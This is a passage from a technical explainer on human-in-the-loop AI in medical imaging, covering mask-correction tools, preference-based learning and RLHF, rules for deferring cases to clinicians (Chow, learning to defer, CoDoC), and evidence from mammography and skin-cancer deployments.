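| Bassi and colleagues, model-drawn masks | One radiologist | Larger tumours | 52 | 18 |

The time savings are probably real because they are so large, but nearly all the timings come from the tools' own developers, and some come from a single user. The RootPainter3D figure covers only the end of the job, when the model had already learned from more than 900 hearts. Correcting a model's outputs also tends to save less time for tumours than for organs. Sporring cites a 2026 test of another system, XpertLoop, in which corrections cut the time by at most 90% for kidneys and 48% for tumours.

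The standard for a finished mask matters as much as the choice of tool. Reen and colleagues counted a mask as acceptable at a Dice score of 0.885, where 1 is perfect overlap. On the pancreas scans, their tool needed two interactions to meet this standard and eight to reach 0.90. MedSAM2, another leading tool, needed three and twelve. The residents' masks had a Dice score of only 0.89 when compared with one another, so most of the extra interactions went towards more precision than the residents achieved.

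How much a correction tool helps also depends on the user's experience. *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (Dong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool for outlining lung nodules in which a left click includes an area and a right click excludes it. The users were a senior radiologist, a medical student and three people with no medical background, who had 90 minutes of training. The tool cut the time by about 30% for everyone except the senior radiologist, who became slightly slower. Accuracy rose for all of them, and most for the non-medical users. But those users often failed on hazy "ground-glass" nodules, which look much like healthy lung, so they were also the least able to notice some of the tool's errors.

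### Simulated clicks and real ones

Many more tests replace the person with a program, which compares the model's mask with the correct one and places the next click on an error. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that such tests leave out the time a doctor spends finding the error, moving between slices and adjusting the contrast. They also can't measure fatigue or anchoring, which here means staying too close to the outline the model proposed.

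Real clicks are also less tidy than simulated ones. Sporring describes RClicks, a project that collected 475,544 clicks from people and used them to build a more realistic simulated user. It needed roughly 5–29% more clicks than the usual simulated user to reach the same accuracy.

A correction can initially make a model's output worse. In *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026), the first simulated click after an initial box lowered the overlap score of MedSAM2 from 71.5 to 68.6, and that of SAM2, a general-purpose model, from 73.1 to 66.6. Both scores recovered by the third click. A real user whose first correction worsens the mask may reasonably give up and draw it by hand.

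Real users have an advantage over simulated ones because they learn how the tool reacts. When Dong and colleagues allowed only one round of prompting, both groups did equally well, with Dice scores of about 0.65. With repeated corrections, the simulated users reached 0.75 and the real ones 0.85. In one demonstration, the senior radiologist needed 14 clicks for a nodule on her first attempt and three by her sixth, although by then she also knew that nodule very well.

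### Teaching the model as well as fixing the mask

Correcting a mask in nnInteractive doesn't change the network, so later patients benefit only if somebody uses the corrected mask for training. Sporring separates correcting the mask from training the model, and shows that a tool can be better at one and worse at the other. In a test with five people outlining organoids (small lumps of lab-grown tissue), Cellpose and a version of Segment Anything for microscopy both took 0.7 seconds per object. Cellpose gave more accurate finished outlines (0.76 against 0.72 on the study's accuracy scale), but models trained with the Segment Anything tool did better on new images (0.51 against 0.42).

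MONAI Label, a free toolkit for hospitals and researchers, lets people correct segmentation masks by clicking or scribbling, and can retrain its model on the results. In one demonstration, the Dice score of a 3D model rose from 0.730 to 0.959 over successive stages of annotation. Sporring cautions that this wasn't a controlled comparison, and that the published timings are too inconsistent to work out how many expert hours the improvement took.

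Retraining lets experts correct masks on a large scale. Bassi and colleagues used it for tumours in nine organs, including the spleen, bladder and stomach, for which public datasets had few masks or none. They needed a reasonably good starting model, because correcting a very bad mask can take as long as drawing a new one. They therefore trained a first model to produce masks that matched the tumours described in hospitals' existing radiology reports, such as a single 3 cm tumour in the spleen.

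The software then adjusted each mask to match its report, for instance by deleting any tumour marked in the wrong organ. Masks that needed large changes went to the radiologists first, because the model had probably missed something in them. The team retrained the model after each round of about 450 corrected masks. Four radiologists finished 1,153 masks in five months.

AbdomenAtlas 1.1 is far larger, with 9,262 CT scans and 251,323 masks that a model drew and a team of six junior and four senior radiologists revised (*How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?*, 2025). At three minutes per mask, revising them all would have taken each of the ten radiologists more than 1,250 hours. Many of the masks probably got only a quick look, which may be fine for a liver but is riskier for a small tumour.

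### Correcting the model's reasons

A model can be right for a bad reason. Suppose most of the hospital's tumour patients had their scans on an old machine that prints a mark in the corner. A model could learn to predict tumours from the mark. Its answers on the archive would be mostly right, so a radiologist who checked only the answers would find few errors.

Explanatory interactive learning lets the radiologist correct the model's reason as well as its label. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) describes a loop in which the algorithm chooses a scan and displays its prediction and the features that contributed most to it. The radiologist supplies the right label and marks any feature the model shouldn't be using. The software can turn her objection into extra training examples, such as copies of the scan with the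 corner mark altered and the label unchanged, or add a penalty to the error score used in training.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced a widely used penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the model's weights small, the error score becomes

$$L=-\sum_n\log p(y_n\mid\mathbf{x}_n)+\lambda\sum_n\sum_d\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log p(k\mid\mathbf{x}_n)\right)^2$$

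The first part is the usual penalty for wrong answers. In the second, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert has marked feature $d$ of scan $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's predictions across all labels $k$ would shift if that feature changed slightly. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part relative to the first.

For logistic regression, a simple model with two labels, the derivative is $w(1-2p)$, where $w$ is the weight on the feature and $p$ is the predicted probability of a tumour. If the corner mark has a weight of 2 and $p=0.9$, the penalty for that scan is $\lambda(2\times-0.8)^2=2.56\lambda$. Cutting the weight to 0.5 reduces the penalty to $0.16\lambda$ if other evidence keeps $p$ at 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model towards other evidence. That evidence may be another trace of the old machine, such as a typical graininess, which the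 radiologist would also have to notice.

An expert can correct only the outputs she sees, and the algorithm chooses which ones to show her. Popordanoska and colleagues demonstrated the danger with an artificial dataset of 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 small clusters. Starting from five labelled points, an algorithm that selected its most uncertain cases for labelling kept choosing points near the red clusters it had already found. It misclassified the other clusters with high confidence, so it never selected points from them. A user watching this process would have seen more and more correct answers with sensible explanations and concluded that the model was working.

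The proposed remedy is to show the user a summary of the whole model and let her choose the next example. In the test, this led the user to the missing clusters. But that user was a program that could consistently pick out the region with the most errors, and the data had only two dimensions. A radiologist would find this much harder with a summary of thousands of scans. She would also still need a random test set, whatever the explanations look like.

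### Comparing two treatments

To correct an output, an expert must be able to produce the right answer or at least recognise it. For a treatment plan there may be no right answer, and a doctor will often find it easier to say that plan $r$ is better than plan $c$ for this patient than to score each plan from 0 to 100. To score them, she would have to decide how many points a month of life is worth and how many to take off for severe nausea. Another doctor would use the scale differently, and her own 70 might mean something else a few days later.

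However, each comparison provides little information. Ten plans need only ten scores, but ranking them by comparing pairs can take 22 or more comparisons. Software can reduce the number by choosing informative pairs, much as active learning chooses which scans to label.

To learn from comparisons, Holzinger describes a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each option has a value to the doctor, $f$, and each time she judges it, a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts the value she perceives. She picks whichever option seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, then

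$$P(r\succ c)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{f(r)-f(c)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here $r\succ c$ means that she prefers $r$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula includes $\sqrt2$ because both options carry an error. If $r$ is better by 1 and $\sigma=1$, the probability is $\Phi(0.71)$, or about 0.76, so she would choose the worse plan about one time in four. With a difference of 2, the probability rises to 0.92.

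The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses a slightly different curve:

$$P(r\succ c)=\frac{e^{f(r)}}{e^{f(r)}+e^{f(c)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(r)-f(c))}}$$

A difference of 1 now gives a probability of 0.73. The formula also works in reverse. If doctors prefer $r$ in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimated difference is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. With many options, a program looks for the values that make all the recorded choices as probable as possible.

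Both models use only the differences between the plans' values, so adding 10 to every value changes nothing. The comparisons therefore show which plan is better, but not whether either is good. A doctor who thinks both plans are dangerous needs another way to report that.

*Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) applied comparisons to cancer therapy. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, normally with a numerical reward for each outcome. An earlier simulation of cancer treatment had given a patient's death a reward of −60, a number with no medical basis. Fürnkranz and colleagues used the same simulated patients, each with a tumour size and a level of toxicity from the drug. The program chose a dose every month for six months. A higher dose shrank the tumour but increased toxicity, and both tumour size and toxicity affected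 the risk of death.

The program compared what happened after different doses instead of adding up rewards. It counted survival as better than death. If the patient survived both times, it counted one course as better only if that course was at least as good on both final tumour size and peak toxicity. Otherwise, it recorded no preference. From these comparisons, it learned to rank the doses for a patient in a given condition.

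Holzinger calls this a good example of a human in the loop because an expert could supply such judgements, but in the simulation a fixed rule supplied them. The rule also left out the cases where a doctor's opinion would be most useful, such as when a treatment leaves a smaller tumour but causes worse side effects. The study shows that a program can learn from comparisons without numerical rewards, but it doesn't test whether oncologists would make those comparisons consistently.

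### From comparisons to language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same idea with a neural network as $f$. People compare pairs of outputs, and the network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. A second program then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model can score millions of outputs that nobody has looked at, a modest number of comparisons can be enough to train the second program. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used about 900 comparisons of short video clips to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

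In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the method to make language models follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

An AI model can also make the comparisons. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a model judge which of two answers was less harmful according to written principles, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues used AI feedback to train a model to summarize text. Human evaluators preferred its summaries to those of a model trained without feedback 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback. For mathematics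 and programming, developers can often reward answers that pass an automatic check instead of collecting preferences.

AI feedback can therefore replace people in much of the routine comparing, but somebody still has to write the principles and check that the AI's judgements match what people want. Similarly, for *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 physicians write criteria for good answers in 5,000 conversations about health. A language model then graded answers against these criteria, so the physicians didn't have to judge every answer. In 2026, researchers were still collecting doctors' judgements case by case where no trustworthy automatic judge existed, as with the tumours in Merlin Plus.

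### When experts disagree

All of these methods treat the expert's response as what the model should learn, so they work only to the extent that experts agree. For outlines, the Dice score can measure agreement between two people as well as between a person and a model.

| What they outlined | Who | Agreement (Dice) |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours in nine organs (Bassi and colleagues) | Two radiologists | 0.53 |
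| 12 tumours for radiotherapy (Isensee and colleagues) | A resident and a specialist | 0.84 |
| Pancreatic tumours (earlier figure that Bassi and colleagues cite) | Pairs of readers | 0.86 |
| Organs, vessels and tumours (Reen and colleagues) | Nine residents | 0.89 |

If two outlines are the same size, a score of 0.53 means that they share only 53% of their area or volume. A model that scored 0.53 against one of those radiologists would match her outlines as well as her colleague does, but nobody could tell from the score whether its errors were worse than his. More corrections from her would teach the model her habits, which her colleague might then undo.

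Low agreement among experts also makes it easy to claim that a tool matches them. Isensee and colleagues conclude that nnInteractive performs at expert level because its masks didn't differ significantly more from the doctors' masks than the doctors' masks differed from each other. But a test on 12 tumours could easily miss a real difference. The tool's median agreement with the specialist was 0.79, somewhat below the resident's 0.84.

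Experts' disagreements are commonly settled by a vote. In a public collection of lung scans that Dong and colleagues used, at least three radiologists outlined each nodule, and the reference mask keeps the voxels that at least two of them marked. This removes individual slips, but also the edge of a tumour that only the most careful reader noticed. For radiotherapy, Buchner and colleagues report that shared guidelines substantially reduce disagreement about how much tissue to treat. They also describe software that draws a band of plausible boundaries instead of a single line, so the doctor can see where her judgement is most needed.

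Disagreements about reasons are harder to resolve. If one radiologist marks the tissue around a tumour as irrelevant and another relies on it to judge whether the tumour is spreading, the penalty will teach the model to ignore evidence that the second considers essential. A vote could decide whose marking to use, but the model would lose useful information if the majority was wrong.

Comparisons can hide disagreement between doctors. A 76% preference for plan $r$ could mean that every doctor slightly prefers $r$ but sometimes chooses $c$. It could also mean that 76% of doctors always choose $r$ and 24% always choose $c$. The formula gives the same difference in value in both cases. Asking each doctor several times would reveal the shared preference in the first case. In the second, it would show only that the two groups want different things, and the model would favour the larger group's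 choice.

The contractors who trained Ouyang and colleagues' model agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. If two people chosen at random from a group agree that often, even a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual's choice at most 84% of the time. More comparisons would make the estimate of the majority's view more precise but wouldn't raise that limit. Where the disagreement is about values, such as how much suffering a longer life is worth, the patient's own preference may matter more than the average doctor's.

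## Deciding which cases go to a person once the system is in use

Once a model is accurate enough to use on patients, the hospital has to decide how much of the scan reading its radiologists will still do. One option is for a radiologist to read every scan and make every decision, with the model's output as advice. This saves little of her time, and the model's benefit depends on how she responds to the advice.

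Another option is deferral, in which the model decides some cases alone and passes the rest to a person. This can save far more time, but nobody looks at the cases the model decides.

The radiologist and the model can also read every scan independently and get a further opinion when they disagree. If each misses 10% of tumours and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If the same tumours are hard for both, they could both miss as many as 10%. Either way, someone has to review the extra false alarms.

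Breast-screening programmes have tried all of these. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a third reader or a consensus meeting settles disagreements. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that added software as a third independent reader. The radiologists didn't see the software's scores, and a mammogram with a high enough score went to the consensus meeting even if both radiologists had passed it. Software can also replace the second radiologist. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation in which doing this with Google's system cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%.

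### Chow's rule

A system that defers needs a rule for when to do it. The classic rule, which Chow published in 1970, is for a model that can either decide or abstain. Suppose a correct decision costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs $c$. The model should abstain when

$$1-P(y_1\mid x)\ge c$$

The left side is the least-confidence score from active learning, which is the chance that the model's most likely label is wrong.

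*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two labels and $c=0.2$. With these values, the hospital's model would answer "tumour" if the probability of a tumour is above 0.8, answer "no tumour" if it is below 0.2, and abstain in between. If $c$ were above 0.5, the model would never abstain, because the more likely of two labels is wrong at most half the time.

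The hospital can work out $c$ from its own costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) bases the threshold on how much more abstaining costs than a right answer and how much more a wrong answer costs than a right one. Dividing the first difference by the second gives $c$. If abstaining costs €40, a right answer €10 and a wrong one €1,510, then $c=(40-10)/(1510-10)=0.02$, and the model should decide only when it is more than 98% likely to be right.

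In medicine, some errors are much worse than others. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule in a form that allows for this, in which the model abstains when the expected loss from its answer is at least $c$, the loss from abstaining. Suppose the loss is 50 for a missed tumour, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a referral. If the probability of a tumour is $p$, the answer "no tumour" has an expected loss of $50p$, and "tumour" has an expected loss of $1-p$. Both are at least 0.5 when $p$ is between 1% and 50%, so scans in that range are referred. A scan with a 3% probability of a tumour goes to the radiologist even though "no tumour" is 97% likely to be right.

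### Learning to defer

Chow's $c$ is the same for every case, as if the doctor were equally good at all of them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives a medical example of how this can go wrong. A model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient would be better off with the model's answer. The paper's alternative, learning to defer, accounts for the doctor's strengths and weaknesses. Madras and colleagues prove that it reduces to ordinary abstaining if the doctor's expected loss is the same on every case.

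Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule for when every error costs the same. With the cost of the doctor's time, $c(x)$, added, the model should refer a case when

$$1-P(y_1\mid x)\ \ge\ P(m\neq y\mid x)+c(x)$$

Here $m$ is the doctor's answer and $y$ is the right one. The model refers a case when its expected loss exceeds the doctor's expected loss plus the cost of her time. The doctor may have information the model lacks, such as what she felt when she examined the patient. The system has to predict from the scan alone whether that information will help her.

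To learn the rule, the system needs past cases with both the right answer and the doctor's answer. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more label. The model divides a total of 1 among the ordinary labels and "defer", and training makes this error score small:

$$L=-\log q_y(x)-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

The $q$'s are the shares, and $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if the doctor was right and 0 if she was wrong. Every case pushes up the share for the correct label, and the cases she got right also push up the share for "defer".

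With enough data and a flexible enough model, each label's share approaches its probability divided by $1+P(m=y\mid x)$, and the share for "defer" approaches $P(m=y\mid x)$ divided by the same number. Suppose a scan has a 70% probability of showing a tumour, and the doctor is right on 85% of such scans. The shares are 0.38 for "tumour", 0.16 for "no tumour" and 0.46 for "defer", so the scan goes to the doctor. If she is right on only 60%, "defer" gets 0.38 and "tumour" gets 0.44, so the model labels the scan.

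Training the model and the referral rule together also lets the model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, while a simple model trained on all the cases is likely to do badly on both groups. If the system refers the larger group to the expert, the model can learn to classify the smaller one well. But the hospital then depends on that expert, because the model may be nearly useless for the larger group.

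### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a hospital's AI system has high confidence in its answers on 800 of 1,000 cases and is right on 97% of those 800. It has low confidence on the other 200 and is right on 72% of them. The hospital can accept all of the system's answers or refer the 200 low-confidence cases to a doctor.

| Who decides the 200 cases | Right among the 800 | Right among the 200 | Total right |
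|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 776 | 144 | 920 |
| A doctor who is right on 85% of them | 776 | 170 | 946 |
| A doctor who is right on 70% of them | 776 | 140 | 916 |

Referral helps only if the doctor is more accurate than the AI on the referred cases, and her overall accuracy can be a poor guide to that. A doctor who is right on 85% of every kind of case would get 850 right alone, 70 fewer than the AI, but referring the 200 to her still adds 26 correct answers. Another doctor might be right on 99% of the 800 but only 70% of the 200. Alone she would get 932 right, more than the AI, yet referring the 200 to her would reduce the number of correct answers. It would be better to give her the 800 and leave the AI the 200 on which it has low confidence.

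Referring only some of the 200 can give better results. Suppose the doctor who averages 70% is right on 90 of the first 100 and 50 of the second, while the AI is right on 72 of each. If only the first hundred go to the doctor, the total rises to 938. A threshold on the AI's confidence can't separate the two groups if their scores are alike, but learning to defer can if something else in the scans distinguishes them.

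The hospital also has to decide whether 26 more correct answers are worth 200 readings. At five minutes per reading, each additional correct answer takes about 38 minutes of the doctor's time. That would be little time to spend finding a missed cancer, but a lot to spend correcting the name of a harmless cyst.

### Calibration

These rules compare probabilities with costs, so they work only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. This means that among the scans to which the model gives a 10% probability of a tumour, about 10% show one, and likewise for every other probability. The hospital can test this by grouping past scans by their predicted probability and checking what share of each group had a tumour.

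Suppose the AI in the example reports an average confidence of 97% on the 800 cases but gets only 88% of them (704) right. A doctor who is right on 95% of such cases would get 760 right, but she sees none of them because the AI's confidence scores are high.

Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* calls impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off, and proposed several thresholds related to the classes. But small errors often do no harm. With a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The hospital should therefore check calibration most carefully near the threshold.

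Calibration alone is also not enough. If 3% of patients have a tumour, a model that gives every scan a 3% probability of showing one is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help the radiologist choose which scans to read.

### CoDoC

Hospitals often buy diagnostic software that they aren't allowed to modify, so they can't train it together with a referral rule. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) developed CoDoC for this situation in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. CoDoC uses only the score the diagnostic AI gives each image.

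CoDoC learns from past cases for which the hospital has the AI's score, the clinicians' verdict and the true outcome, such as a biopsy result. It estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, and refers images to clinicians when the score is in a range where they do better. Because it compares scores with real outcomes, the scores don't have to be calibrated. Few past cases have the same score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. The smoothing helped most when there were few cases to learn from.

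The table gives sensitivity (here, the share of diseased patients detected) followed by specificity (the share of healthy ones cleared), both as percentages.

| Images | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, two readers | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US mammograms, one reader, another AI | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis, manufacturer 3 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |
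| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis, manufacturer 5 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 |

On the UK mammograms, CoDoC would have prevented about eight false alarms per 1,000 healthy women and reduced the number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The UK sensitivities look low because they count every cancer that doctors found within 39 months. The US result is less certain than it looks because its test set contained only about 30 cancers.

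The tuberculosis results are a real version of the 1,000-case example. CoDoC significantly improved three of five commercial systems, but not the two most accurate ones, which were already much better than the radiologists. Dvijotham and colleagues then gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases and allowing up to ten separate referral ranges, but those two systems still showed almost no improvement. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before adopting a referral rule.

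All of these workflows were simulations. The clinicians had read the images earlier, as part of their normal work or for another study, so nobody measured how they would perform on a set of referred cases. Dvijotham and colleagues call for prospective studies to confirm the benefits.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence from real use comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial that assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet).

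*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes software that gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 1–9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never decided a case alone.

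| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate was 12% lower with AI-supported screening, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial's aim was to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and it narrowly succeeded.

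*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that an earlier analysis found a 44% reduction in reading workload, with 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women at screening compared with 5.0. Having only one radiologist read each mammogram would have reduced the workload by 50%, so the programme achieved most of that reduction while keeping a second reader for the riskiest mammograms.

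Sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. With AI, it was $6.4/(6.4+1.55)$, or 80.5%. If the interval rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have been about 78%, so most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from a fall in interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the benefit is probably real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes, but a clear fall in interval cancers would have been stronger evidence.

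The trial supports the arrangement as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of allocating readers from the effect of helping them detect cancers. It also provides little evidence about leaving the radiologist out.

### Cases with no clinician

Some systems already have permission to decide certain cases without human review. DERM, which assesses photographs of skin lesions, is one with published evidence. England's health service can use it for patients whom a GP has urgently referred for suspected skin cancer. NICE, which advises the health service on treatments and technologies, recommended it for three years while further evidence is collected. According to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, a dermatologist reviews any lesion that DERM classifies as cancerous or pre-cancerous. If DERM classifies the lesion as benign, the patient can leave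 the urgent pathway without a clinician reviewing that result.

NICE's *3 Committee discussion* reports that DERM had a sensitivity of 97% for cancer and 95% for melanoma in clinics that already used it. The clinic data covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had the outcomes needed to calculate sensitivity with a recent version. In one study, DERM's sensitivity was 94%, compared with 97% for dermatologists who worked from photographs. The confidence intervals were wide (roughly 85–98% and 89–99.5%), and the study didn't test whether the two were equivalent. The committee correctly concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, but a study of this size could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

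Adding a human reviewer for the lesions that DERM classifies as benign might raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so 1,000 lesions would include about 60 cancers. DERM would miss three of them, and the reviewer would catch perhaps two of those three. To do so, the reviewer would have to look at about 690 lesions, assuming the 73% specificity that some studies found. At two hospital trusts, reviewers overturned 40–50% of DERM's discharges, which here would mean around 300 more patients sent for further assessment, nearly all without cancer. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different studies, but it shows why the decision to add a reviewer depends on the value of a dermatologist's time as well as on accuracy.

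The health service must still provide a professional review for patients with black or brown skin. Hardly anyone in the main studies had black or brown skin.

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara received European certification for software that can report clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening images are normal, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, so the software could greatly reduce the number radiologists have to read. At least one radiologist reads each of the remaining mammograms. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, the company cites seven years of monitoring in real use and tracks performance and equipment changes at each site. The Swedish trial did not go this far, and its results can't be used as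 evidence for reporting mammograms without a radiologist.

Software that screens chest X-rays may need a threshold so cautious that it leaves most of the normal X-rays to radiologists in order to let almost nothing abnormal through. AuntMinnie reports a Danish study of 1,529 patients in which a product called ChestLink could have removed up to 28% of the normal X-rays from radiologists' work. Its maker, Oxipit, cites a Finnish study with a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%.

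### How referral goes wrong

A referral rule based on confidence can't catch an error that the model makes with high confidence, but this matters only if the person would have got the case right. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* shows how often such errors might happen. Of 1,254 breast cancers, 26 had the lowest of ten AI risk scores, but 23 of these were interval cancers, which the radiologists hadn't found at screening either. If the software had cleared every mammogram with the lowest score, the programme would have missed only three of the 949 cancers it found at screening.

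The same data suggest a risk in having only one radiologist read each mammogram that scores below 10. Of the cancers found at screening, 69 had such a score. For 21 of these, only one of the two radiologists had picked out the cancer. A single reader might have missed about half of those 21, or roughly 1% of all the cancers found at screening. The Swedish programme found more cancers overall despite this risk, perhaps because the software also helped the readers.

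A rule can also stop working when the patients change. Suppose a skin clinic where 6% of patients have cancer uses a calibrated model, and a GP's surgery where 1% have it then adopts the same model. Even if the lesions look the same in both places, a score that meant a 50% chance of cancer at the clinic means only about 14% at the surgery. The surgery would refer far too many people if it kept the clinic's threshold.

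New scanners and software updates can have similar effects. When researchers ran Google's mammography system live at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its thresholds because the data differed so much from the earlier data. In another study, the software that the Swedish trial used gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. The update is an improvement, but it also changes which women get a second reader.

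Refitting the rule to local data can often repair it. Dvijotham and colleagues tried their first mammography AI on women from a US population that it hadn't been trained on, and it was less accurate. After they fitted CoDoC to data from other women in that population, the AI and radiologists together did better than either alone. The fitting needed cases with known outcomes, though, and a missed cancer may take years to appear.

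The human's accuracy may also change once the model decides which cases she sees. Madras and colleagues assume that her accuracy on a case doesn't depend on which other cases she sees, which is doubtful if the model takes all the easy ones. Suppose a screening programme has 6 cancers per 1,000 women, and for every 1,000 mammograms the software clears 700 and leaves nearly all the cancers among the other 300. The share of the radiologist's cases with cancer then rises from 0.6% to about 2%. She may become more alert, or start to call back too many healthy women. She may also tire faster and get out of practice at recognising what is normal. If she was right on 85% of the difficult cases when they were mixed with easy ones, her accuracy may be different when she reads only difficult ones.

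A hospital can mix a random sample of the cases the model would have cleared into the radiologist's pile, without telling her which they are. This gives her some ordinary scans to read, shows whether her accuracy is changing, and may reveal some of the model's confident errors. But to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the cleared scans contain a tumour, she would have to read about 3,000 of them and find none. Even then, the check would miss any tumour she can't see herself.

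## Testing whether the person improves the result

A hospital can have its radiologist review every scan or only those the model refers to her. Either way, the hospital should check whether she improves the decisions. That takes three measurements on the same cases: how often she is right alone, how often the model is right alone, and how often the two are right when working together.

Suppose radiologists are right on 80% of scans, an AI on 90%, and the two together on 86%. A trial that compares radiologists with and without the AI would find a gain of six points. This is called augmentation, meaning that people do better with AI than alone. Synergy means that the combination does better than either one alone. There is no synergy in this example, because the AI alone does four points better than the combination.

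Augmentation, meaning that the doctor does better with the AI than without it, is a sensible standard where the law requires a doctor to decide, because the hospital can't use the AI alone. Where the hospital can use the AI alone, the doctor's time is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy unless there is synergy, meaning that the two together also do better than the AI alone. The Swedish mammography trial had no group in which the AI read alone, so it could show augmentation but not synergy.

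Her effect depends on how often she corrects the AI's errors and how often she spoils its right answers. If the AI's accuracy is $a$, she corrects a share $k$ of its wrong answers, and she changes a share $h$ of its right answers to wrong ones, then their accuracy together is

$$A=a(1-h)+(1-a)k$$

In the example, she might correct 4 of the AI's 10 errors per 100 scans and spoil 8 of its 90 right answers. She improves on the AI only if

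$$\frac{k}{h}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

When the AI is right on 90% of scans, she improves the result only if she corrects its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which she spoils its right ones. She corrects 40% of the wrong answers and spoils about 9% of the right ones, a ratio of about 4.5, so she makes the result worse. The same rates would slightly improve the results of an AI that is right on 80% of scans, where the ratio must exceed 4. For an AI that is right on 98%, it must exceed 49.

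### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found 106 experiments that reported all three measurements, in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They took 370 results from these experiments and converted each to Hedges' $g$ to put different kinds of score on one scale. Hedges' $g$ is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

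| People and AI together, compared with | $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
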